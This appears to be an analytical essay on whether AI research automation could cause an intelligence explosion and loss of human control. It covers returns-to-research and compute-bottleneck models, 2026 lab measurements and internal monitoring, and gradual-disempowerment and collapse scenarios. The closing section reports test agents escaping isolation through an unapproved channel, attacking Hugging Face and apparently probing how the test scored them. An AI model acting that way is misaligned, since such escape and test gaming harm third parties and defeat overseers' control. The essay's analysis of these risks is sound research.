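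The loss-of-control reading doesn't depend on a date from history, since neither Good nor Chalmers derived an intelligence explosion from past economic growth. History gives the reading some support, because growth appears to have accelerated when more output led to more inventors. But that doesn't show that machines will become the inventors, or when. A finite date also wouldn't by itself mean that people had lost control to machines. Von Foerster's formula reaches infinity without any intelligent machines, and his proposed solution was for people to have fewer children.

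## Do people remain necessary to the feedback?

In Kremer's model, as in history so far, the inventors are people. It takes more than twenty years to raise and train a researcher, and American factory owners took about forty to reorganise their work around electric motors. A feedback cycle that depends on people cannot go much faster than they can learn and adapt. If AI systems do the inventing, a company can add a researcher in minutes by starting another copy of a program, and an improvement to the program improves every copy.

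The two readings therefore depend on different answers to whether people remain necessary. Supporters of the feedback reading treat people as part of the mechanism, so their reading would describe only the past if machines could run the cycle alone. The loss-of-control reading requires that machines can take over the research and that their results make the next round faster. Economists can state how productive the research would have to be for that to happen.

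### Returns to research

New chip factories and power stations take years to build, so economists often ask what AI systems could achieve on existing computers. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) describe the software version of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems that can do AI research develop better systems, which then do the research faster, without additional chips.

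Suppose that AI does all the research, and that doubling the level of software doubles the amount of research the same chips can do. But each improvement is harder to find than the last. The returns to research, written r, measure how much harder: r is the number of times the software level doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. The pace of the loop then follows in four steps.

1. To double the software once, total research effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
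2. Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before.
3. After each doubling, the AI researchers get through twice as much research per month.
4. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before.

If r is 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. If r is 1.25, each doubling needs 1.74 times as much research as the last, but a workforce twice as productive finishes it in 0.87 of the time. If r is 0.77, each doubling needs 2.46 times as much research and takes 1.23 times as long as the last. The table compares these cases when the first doubling takes a year.

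| Doublings of the software level | Years from start, r = 1.25 | Years from start, r = 1 | Years from start, r = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 5 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 10 | 30 |
| 20 | 7.2 | 20 | 269 |
| Infinitely many | 7.7 | Never | Never |

With r at 1.25, infinitely many doublings take only about 7.7 times as long as the first. This is hyperbolic growth, which population once followed. With r at 0.77, the software never stops improving, but the twentieth doubling takes about fifty years. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that Good's explosion might not follow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough, as in the last column.

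No program can become infinitely efficient, so r must eventually fall below 1 even if it starts above it. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) say that the amount of progress before then depends on how much automation speeds up research at the outset, the returns to research after that, and how far software is from its limits. They give a 60 per cent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress at the present rate into one year. That figure depends heavily on judgement, because nobody has measured how far software is from its limits.

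### What past research suggests about r

Nobody has observed r for research that AI does alone, because people have taken part in all research so far, so economists estimate it from past data. When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. At 1.2, each doubling would take 89% as long as the one before, and at 1.9 it would take 72% as long.

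*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* concludes from these figures that falling returns alone would not stop an explosion, but warns that this conclusion relies on limited data and simplified models. One reason for caution is that AI companies were also buying far more chips during the years the data covers, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from being able to run more experiments. That benefit would disappear if the amount of hardware were fixed.

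### The dispute over computing power

Researchers test an idea about training by training a model, often many times. If a company had a million AI researchers but no more chips, they would all be waiting for the same computers. Whether this would stop the feedback loop depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. A researcher with better judgement might pick the one experiment in ten that is worth running. But if nobody can tell good ideas from bad ones without a test, extra thinking would only add to the ideas waiting to be tested.

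Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily researchers can replace computing power. If it is above 1, enough researchers can make up for any shortage of computing power, but if it is below 1, the available computing power limits research output no matter how many researchers there are. For example, if the elasticity is 0.5 and the two inputs matter equally at the start, an unlimited supply of researchers would only double research output.

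Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, using changes in their relative prices. If a company buys many more chips per researcher when chips get cheaper, it can presumably substitute one for the other fairly easily. In their basic model, the two inputs were substitutes. They then fitted a second model to the same data, assuming that useful experiments must grow along with the most advanced systems. In that model the inputs were complements, which would put a ceiling on progress from increasing only one of them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with seven others, calls the findings inconclusive.

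Even the case between these two would weaken the loop. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum of Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes a calculation with an elasticity of exactly 1, in which computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research output. Doubling the researchers on fixed hardware would then raise output by only 26 per cent, and effective returns would be about a third as large. An r between 1.2 and 1.9 would fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, and each doubling would take longer than the last. This is one of the better reasons to doubt an explosion, and it comes from the same two economists who supplied one of the better estimates in favour of one.

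Eth and Davidson answer that the loop lets the same chips run more experiments, because better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power needed for a given training run. If each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of experiments, the supply of experiments keeps pace with the supply of researchers, and the original r still applies. They respond similarly to the objection that training a new system from scratch takes months, since a more efficient algorithm allows a shorter run. However, a company that uses an efficiency gain to save time cannot use the same gain to improve the model, so training time should weaken the acceleration even where it does not prevent it.

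The answer works only if small experiments are informative, and there is some evidence that they are not. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year for small training runs but 2.5-fold a year for the largest. Some improvements evidently help only with a lot of computing power, and researchers without enough of it for large runs might miss them. In an extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping until someone built more computers.

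Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation, though. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit very large computers because they expected to have them. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have reason to look for ideas that work without more chips. It is hard to tell the two explanations apart using past data, since the supply has never stopped growing. This seems to be the crux of the dispute, and an experiment could help resolve it. Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies give their teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, although they admit this would be expensive.

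Computing power is scarce now, as a recent episode at OpenAI shows. On 7 August 2026, the company restricted work on Astra, its most advanced model, because of early evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's post about AI's part in the company's own research, reports how it reassigned its chips. In the following week, OpenAI assigned 59.2 per cent fewer chips to one kind of training for Astra-class models and 17.2 per cent more to the same training for other models, which made up for about 85 per cent of the reduction. The researchers apparently had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips. But we can't tell from this how valuable those experiments were, which matters more for the feedback loop.

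### A cycle that needs people and still speeds up

The definition of r assumed that AI does all the research. If people still did a tenth of the work, Thorstad's bottleneck would limit research to ten times its old pace. This limit doubles each time the human share halves, so if the next AI system left people only a twentieth of the work, the limit would rise to twenty times the old pace.

So the cycle could keep speeding up while still needing people, provided that the part only they can do kept shrinking. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this possibility. It treats research as many tasks that complement one another, so plenty of one cannot make up for a lack of another. Greater efficiency yields more AI research from each chip, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Once AI work is abundant, the human tasks limit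 the pace of research, so further acceleration has to come mostly from capability rather than efficiency. The model deliberately leaves out the computing power that experiments and training need, so it cannot settle the previous dispute.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also concludes, from what it calls indirect evidence, that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough. But the last tasks left to people may be the hardest to automate. If people still had to do five of every hundred hours of the original work indefinitely, research would level off at twenty times its old pace, and automation would not accelerate it further.

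This possibility weakens a common assumption in both readings, that a cycle with people in it must be slow. Engelbart's loop always included people, and he expected it to speed up. In this model, it speeds up because people do less and less of the work.

### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues look for what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in the number of people, the number of chips or other outside inputs. They test for it with a product of three numbers:

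r × m × n > 1

Here n is the percentage by which AI becomes more capable when its algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient, and m is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1 per cent more capable. The product is the further improvement that a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms eventually brings about. In the simple loop, doubling the software doubled the research, so m times n was 1 and only r mattered. When people still do much of the research, m is smaller.

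They take r to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with an index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one score. Judging by past models, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort, so each point must add about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point more than Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would have met the condition if replacing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

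It probably did not. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was doubtful. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent for each point. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms would then increase research effort by about half and lead to a little more than half of a further doubling, so the improvements would fade out if nothing else were growing.

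Cunningham and colleagues think that the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also cite a survey of technical workers by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, that would be only 2 to 4 per cent a point. Surveys like these are weak evidence. In a 2025 controlled trial by Joel Becker and colleagues, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they had taken 19 per cent longer with it. METR (2026), reviewing a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February, also criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

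The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on r. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of algorithmic progress for advanced models, which range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. The table shows what each estimate would imply if research effort triples every year and n stays the same.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Implied r | Extra research effort needed per index point |
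|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18 per cent |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15 per cent |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13 per cent |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7 per cent |

With the tenfold estimate, a gain of 9 per cent a point would already exceed the threshold. This isn't the most likely case, because it combines the highest figure for algorithms with a survey result that is probably inflated. Still, the conclusion that the loop does not yet sustain itself is a best guess, and different inputs from the published range can reverse it.

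The 9 per cent is also an average over about a year and a half. Cunningham and colleagues expect that recent points have been worth more than earlier ones, as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. So the latest point could be above the threshold while the average is below it.

Even if the loop crossed the threshold, it might not stay above it. AI may speed up some parts of model training much more than others. If two parts each account for half the cost and AI makes one of them free, training still costs half as much as before, and further progress depends on the other part. Some parts also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical power can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, which could look like the start of an explosion for a while.

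The acceleration might also be limited to tasks whose results are easy to check. A computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster, so AI can practise that kind of optimisation largely without help. It is much harder to check whether a company has reorganised itself well or whether a line of research will matter in ten years. AI systems could therefore rapidly get better at improving AI while people stayed as necessary as ever to most work in the wider economy, which makes up most of the cycle in the feedback reading.

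### What the laboratories measured in 2026

The surveys ask people how much AI helps them. In September 2026, two companies published measurements of what AI was doing in their research.

Anthropic's index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction, and that at AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rated its research and development by examining internal records, including Slack messages. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*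 reports that Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work the company measured.

The rise within six months is striking, even allowing for Anthropic rating its own work with a prototype. But the index measures AI's share of the work, which may differ a lot from its share of the progress. If AI takes over many routine tasks, the index rises even when people still have all the ideas that matter. The index could also understate the change if AI led only a few, decisive tasks.

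By OpenAI's count, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by the middle of August, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked. The ratio is a poor guide to output, because an agent that spends eight hours on a mistake still counts as a full day. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to its agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

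The company also used an automated classifier to estimate how long each task that researchers gave the agents would have taken a person and, where possible, whether the agents succeeded. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The analysis may overstate the agents' success because it left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which are common in research.

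OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. A stronger feedback loop would produce this kind of result, but so could the company's much greater computing power, and OpenAI acknowledges that the two are hard to separate. It thinks agents are meaningfully accelerating its research, but that overall progress will probably not keep up with experiment counts, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

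Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which a model has to reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and were close to the maximum score fifteen months later. Researchers need to be able to reproduce results, but in this test somebody else has already chosen the question and found the answer.

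Finding improvements is harder. Volunteers have spent years competing to train a small language model called NanoGPT as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements made the training 33 times faster, with only small contributions from AI agents. METR used the competition to estimate how much work people need to do to make progress. Interviews with two of the most active contributors and separate estimates by an AI model both suggested about 16 hours for each 1 per cent gain in speed, a figure METR calls very uncertain. The contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so an AI system that could test ideas with little effort would help a great deal, even if its ideas were no better than a person's.

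### Which parts of the work people have left

People have largely stopped doing some parts of the work. They write a shrinking share of the code, and they are starting to help one another with it less. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken down. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team ended its sessions. This evidence is small but fairly good, because nobody set up office hours to measure automation, and the researchers had no reason to stay away if the agents were not helping.

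Elsewhere, people have moved to the next task. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that reviewing code became the bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing so much of it. Anthropic still needed its engineers, but now to review the code. The same thing happened in factories when machines took over making parts and people did more of the inspection. This shift keeps people in the cycle for as long as they are better than the machines at the new task, which may not be long.

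Machines are already taking over some of the checking. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. An automated monitor screened more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. According to Mint, a separate system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' activity each week for further automated review and passed about 50 of them to people. No human staff could read everything that 30,000 agents do. People still decide what the monitors should check for, but they review only a very small part of the activity that the monitors screen.

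Setting the direction of research has changed least. OpenAI states that people still choose its priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to expand or stop a project. When it classified its agents' text by type of work, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. This is only limited evidence that agents do little planning, because decisions take few words, and the head of a laboratory can direct its work while writing little of its text.

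There are some signs that research taste, the ability people most often expect to keep, may not stay human. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of the decisions that human researchers and AI models made about AI research. Models from 2025 did better than the people 50 per cent of the time, and in April 2026 a model called Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time. However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and it tested choosing the next step in an existing project, which is much easier than deciding which project to start.

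All these measurements record who did the work, not who was needed for it. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "automatability" to separate the two. Research is automatable once AI could make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost, even if companies go on employing the researchers because of regulation or habit. The measurements can also understate the need for people. If AI does 99 per cent of the hours but would go badly wrong without people doing the remaining 1 per cent, people are as necessary as before. The direct test would be to take people out of a research project and see whether its results got worse. The occasional human interventions at OpenAI suggest that results on longer tasks often would.

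Outsiders can check little of this. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is not good enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that most of that evidence depends on what companies choose to release. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own employees'. These evaluators could at least check how the company rates its work.

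### People outside the laboratory

If computing power limits the software loop, the loop has to pass through the rest of the economy, where people have other roles. Cunningham and colleagues include this route in their model. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. Even if AI did all the research, this larger loop would need chip factories, power stations and customers, and it would move only as fast as people build and buy things. Combined, the two loops can also accelerate when neither would alone.

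The larger loop gives people who know nothing about AI research some influence over its pace. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Customers also have influence, but for now less than investors, who provide most of the money AI companies spend. Investors pay because of what they expect AI to earn, so the growth in computing power currently depends on people's beliefs about the future as well as on what AI has already done.

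## Is control lost suddenly, by degrees or not at all?

Investors, customers and protesters can all change the pace of AI development, but none of them controls it, and it is hard to say who does. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity has no central authority, no explicit goals and no mechanism designed to steer it. The paper therefore defines control at this scale as a collective ability to set and change the goals that determine people's future. By this definition, Americans kept control of electricity even though nobody planned how it would spread, because they could still regulate the companies that supplied it.

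The speed of a change does not determine whether people can redirect it. Sweden moved all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right in one night in 1967, with almost complete control over the change. Greenhouse gases have been building up for two centuries, and no government can stop the build-up alone. Supporters of the feedback reading usually describe gradual change, but a slow cycle can also leave people unable to alter its direction. The two readings therefore do not cover every possibility, and there are at least three answers to how control might be lost.

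Control would be lost suddenly if, within days or months, AI systems gained the means to keep running and no one could switch them off. The clearest evidence would be systems that kept running after their owners had discovered them and tried to shut them down.

A gradual loss is harder to recognise, because people might keep their formal authority throughout. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes human influence on a scale from 0 to 1 and treats disempowerment as permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence. For example, a country that let AI run its tax system would have little influence over that system, but the loss would not be permanent if the country could train new officials within a few years.

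### Economy, culture and state

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the best-known account of loss by degrees in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also need people to work, think and fight, so they tend to break down if they treat people too badly. Kulveit and colleagues think this need matters more than deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because it has always been there.

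In the economy, people could lose control by losing income. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of American output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. People can buy coffee because they earn money by doing useful work for others. If companies replace workers with AI, that money goes to the owners of the AI instead, and companies produce for whoever has money to spend. Competition then pushes reluctant companies to replace their workers too. AI also has a cost advantage unrelated to skill, because employers pay payroll taxes and minimum wages only for people. Once students expect AI to take over an occupation, fewer of them train for it, which makes the AI more necessary.

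People could get richer while losing control. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and pays out 60 in wages. If output grew tenfold while the wage share fell to 10 per cent, total wages would rise to 100 units. Workers would have two-thirds more income but much less influence over what the economy produced. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI companies outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities. In Kulveit and colleagues' illustrative model, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, rising wages would be poor evidence that people were safe.

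Culture has always depended on people to spread ideas, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. This limit weakens if AI systems write, select and pass on most of what circulates. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in training data, and other companies' models could later imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Sydney spread mainly through people who found it fascinating, so the example shows that AI can take part in cultural change, but not yet that culture can do without a human audience.

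States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Governments that live on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states, are often less responsive to their citizens because they need less from them. Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar effect if governments come to depend on taxing AI profits. Automated police and armies would remove another check, since human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to advise them, draft their laws and interpret the result.

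One might expect these three systems to correct one another, with governments regulating companies and voters disciplining governments. Kulveit and colleagues think that the connections can just as easily make matters worse, in a cycle like this one:

1. Companies replace workers with AI, so the companies' owners gain income and workers lose bargaining power.
2. The owners spend some of that income on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.
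3. Laws and public attitudes become friendlier to automation.
4. More companies replace workers, and the owners have more to spend.

Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it solves poverty, but citizens who used to fund the government now depend on it. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence, requiring human oversight of important decisions, taxing AI revenue, and building AI delegates to represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs companies, the more reason they have to evade it.

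The argument about the state is probably too strong as a general rule. Norway found large amounts of oil in 1969 and is still one of the world's most democratic countries, apparently because its institutions were already strong. Pensioners do little paid work almost everywhere, yet politicians court them because they vote. But the Norwegian government still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse and pay taxes, and pensioners live among workers who expect to retire. Nobody has observed a state that needs almost none of its citizens. These cases suggest that good institutions can survive the loss of some of the state's dependence on its citizens that produced them, but they don't show how much.

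Kulveit and colleagues describe the same kind of cycle as the feedback reading, but theirs ends in a loss of control. In their account, this can happen without an intelligence explosion, a specific date or a machine that wants power. Each round gives people less reason to stay capable and less power to object, whereas Engelbart wanted each round to make people more capable.

### Small failures and a sudden collapse

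The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a different path to a similarly bleak outcome. She contrasts decisive risk, in which a superintelligence causes a single overwhelming disaster, with accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms from ordinary AI systems weaken a society's ability to recover. In the accumulative case, a shock that a healthier society would have survived eventually causes an irreversible collapse.

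Her example is set in 2040. By then, fake images and recordings have made people distrust the news, household devices have given criminals ways into important networks, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust one another fail to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No single AI system in the story could have caused all this.

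Slow damage can lead to sudden collapse. Suppose that each failure in a network of power grids, banks and hospitals causes k further failures on average. If k is below 1, one initial failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − k) failures in total, which is 2 if k is 0.5, 10 if k is 0.9, and 100 if k is 0.99. If k is above 1, the chain may continue until most of the network has failed. A society's k might rise from 0.5 to 0.99 over twenty years with very little sign of it until the next failure. The gradual damage Kasirzadeh describes can therefore end in a break almost as sharp as Vinge's, without a superhuman mind.

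Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as people saw when COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is evidence for both sides, though. It spread worldwide within months, but supply chains recovered, companies produced vaccines within a year, and no country's government collapsed for good. Nobody knows the value of k for the world as a whole, so the scenario is coherent but its probability is unknown. Whatever the value of k, Kasirzadeh suggests that separate bodies monitor each sector and share data about how failures interact, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She also wants central oversight of the most advanced AI.

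### Slow diffusion and continued control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that people can stay in control. Their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, makes the case for this and compares AI to electricity and the internet. They do not use "normal" to mean minor, and in a guide written that September for their newsletter of the same name, they complain that only in Silicon Valley could people take their position for scepticism.

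Their argument depends on the stages between inventing something and changing society with it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the paper, Narayanan describes four: researchers develop a method, such as language models; companies turn it into products, such as AI code editors; individuals start using them; and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. Better models speed up the first stage and sometimes the second, but they do little to make a hospital change its procedures or a legislature change the law. Narayanan therefore expects the effects to unfold over decades, as they did when factories adopted electric motors.

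Narayanan and Kapoor warn against confusing deployment with diffusion. A company can make a new model available to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may not use it. According to the guide, almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose one on any given day. In a survey by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024. Both figures are more than a year old, so they are weak evidence of how quickly people are adopting newer AI agents.

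The guide makes a separate argument about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that people can control an AI system without first giving it the right values, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Engineers already limit what software can access, monitor what it does and build in ways to shut it off. They argue that harm occurs when someone deploys a system, so companies, regulators and users have many chances to prevent it. They favour resilience, which means preparing institutions to absorb surprises nobody can predict. They acknowledge that a reader could accept their forecast of slow economic change but reject their confidence about control.

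That separation is the weakest part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Slow diffusion is compatible with gradual disempowerment, since Kulveit and colleagues also assume that no sudden advance takes place. A forum post, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, makes a related point. When machines replaced muscle power, people could turn to work that needed brains. If AI systems replace most of that work over several decades, the post suggests, "normal" is the wrong word for the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that decades give people time to choose which decisions to keep for themselves. But people would have to use that time, and the competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe would work against them throughout.

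Another dispute is over how capable AI might become. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people evolved on the African savanna, where nothing selected for the best possible forecasts, so there is no reason to think that human forecasting has reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in the guide that human ability does not depend on biology alone, because people also improve by mastering tools, including AI. They think that heavy computation gives a machine a decisive advantage in chess but not in forecasting, where a trained team with fairly simple tools can be almost as accurate as possible. Forecasting contests can test that claim, but Alexander's argument from evolution leaves open how much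 room for improvement remains.

Narayanan and Kapoor have revised some details. In the guide, they admit that they were wrong to dismiss the feeling that AI is arriving unusually fast as an illusion that every generation has about its own technology. People who bought a computer in the 1990s had years to get used to the idea, whereas people now have to decide about each new AI feature as soon as it appears. They also concede in a note that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, although they doubt that this would produce superintelligence. In 2026, both co-wrote a paper that proposes measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). An agent that is right 95 per cent of the time but fails unpredictably is harder to control. It is also hard to trust with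 anything important, which gives companies a reason to adopt it slowly.

### Jedlička's critique

The Czech philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds the gradual scenarios implausible for a different reason. He argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. use "exclusively" positive feedback, which strengthens the danger, and leave out the negative feedback that would hold it back. In their scenarios, he says, society slides towards catastrophe almost without opposition. He regards this as a form of technological determinism, since people merely react while the technology develops.

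Jedlička lists several ways in which people might interrupt the slide:

- **Interpretation.** People act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not it is true. If enough customers think that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Workers who blame AI for layoffs may organise against it even if bad management was the cause.
- **Conflict.** Companies and workers that profit from AI could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", while people who lose their jobs or independence form a movement against it. Skilled professionals might organise more effectively than earlier victims of automation. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win protection from AI.
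- **Lock-in.** Early choices, such as whether companies publish their models or keep them closed, can be hard to reverse later.
- **Divergence between countries.** The European Union, China and the United States regulate AI very differently, so disempowerment might not be uniform or worldwide.
- **Attachment and defiance.** Some people will grow fond of AI companions and defend them, while others will resent systems that seem to limit their freedom and will resist.

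These authors also consider negative feedback, so the charge that they count only positive feedback is overstated. Kasirzadeh draws her path to collapse as a zigzag to allow for local recoveries. She also mentions citizens who resist surveillance, though in her account governments respond with more surveillance, and she asks at what point negative feedback can no longer contain a crisis. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts, protest and revolution. They raise the objection that people would notice and coordinate, but answer that AI would weaken each form of resistance. They also consider countries that reject AI, but fear that those countries would become poorer and weaker than the rest.

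A narrower version of the charge holds. Both scenarios include resistance, but neither has a way to represent how much its success depends on timing. If AI makes workers easier to replace, a strike now might win rules that still apply in twenty years, when a new strike may fail. Jedlička doesn't account for timing either. He admits that he has not turned his list into a procedure for building scenarios, and that events might follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted it.

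### A break caused by expectation

Jedlička mainly proposes separating two events that most writers treat as one. The technological singularity is a threshold in AI development. The social singularity is a break in society that people bring about because they expect that threshold, whether or not it is ever reached. Their reaction has to be strong enough to redirect how companies develop AI or how governments regulate it, so ordinary protest or delay does not count.

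In Ulam's sentence, technology approaches a singularity and human affairs then change, but in Jedlička's version human affairs may change first and alter the technology as a result. Predicting the singularity could even frighten people into preventing it, or frighten governments into a race that brings it sooner.

The historical cases have to support two claims, that people can redirect a technology and that expectation alone can make them do so. Most of Jedlička's cases bear only on the first. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. This may understate the effect of the Swing Riots, since the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines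 did not return on the same scale afterwards. But the rioters were reacting to machines that already stood in local barns and had taken away their winter work, not to a distant threshold.

The British railway "gauge war" shows only that a political decision can fix the form of a technology for a very long time. Companies had built tracks of different widths, and in 1846 Parliament settled the dispute by making one width the standard for most new lines. The Great Western Railway, the main user of the wider track, finished converting its lines in 1892. But Parliament was choosing between two kinds of railway, and nobody in the dispute was trying to have fewer railways. The printing press, another of Jedlička's examples, helped to spread the Reformation, but hardly anyone had foreseen this.

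Marx's prediction of revolution is a better example of an expectation that changed events, though it concerned a political upheaval rather than a machine. The movement he inspired organised around it, and governments reacted to it too. In the 1880s, the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced health insurance and pensions partly to weaken the socialists, and such reforms may have helped to prevent the revolution that Marx expected in industrial countries.

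The atomic bomb may be the strongest case. Jedlička mentions the Manhattan Project for its effects on later science policy, but the project's origin fits his idea better. In 1939, Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Germany never came close, but the fear that it would helped to start the American programme that produced one within six years. People's expectations of a technology can therefore change its development, though in this case they sped it up. Expectations led to restraint in 1974, when leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined genes from different species, before anyone had been harmed. Scientists largely complied, and most of the work resumed under safety rules within about two years. Together, the cases make a social singularity believable, but they do not show that it would slow AI down.

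### Incidents and pauses in 2026

Events in 2026 test more directly whether people can predict, steer and stop AI development. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test scored them.

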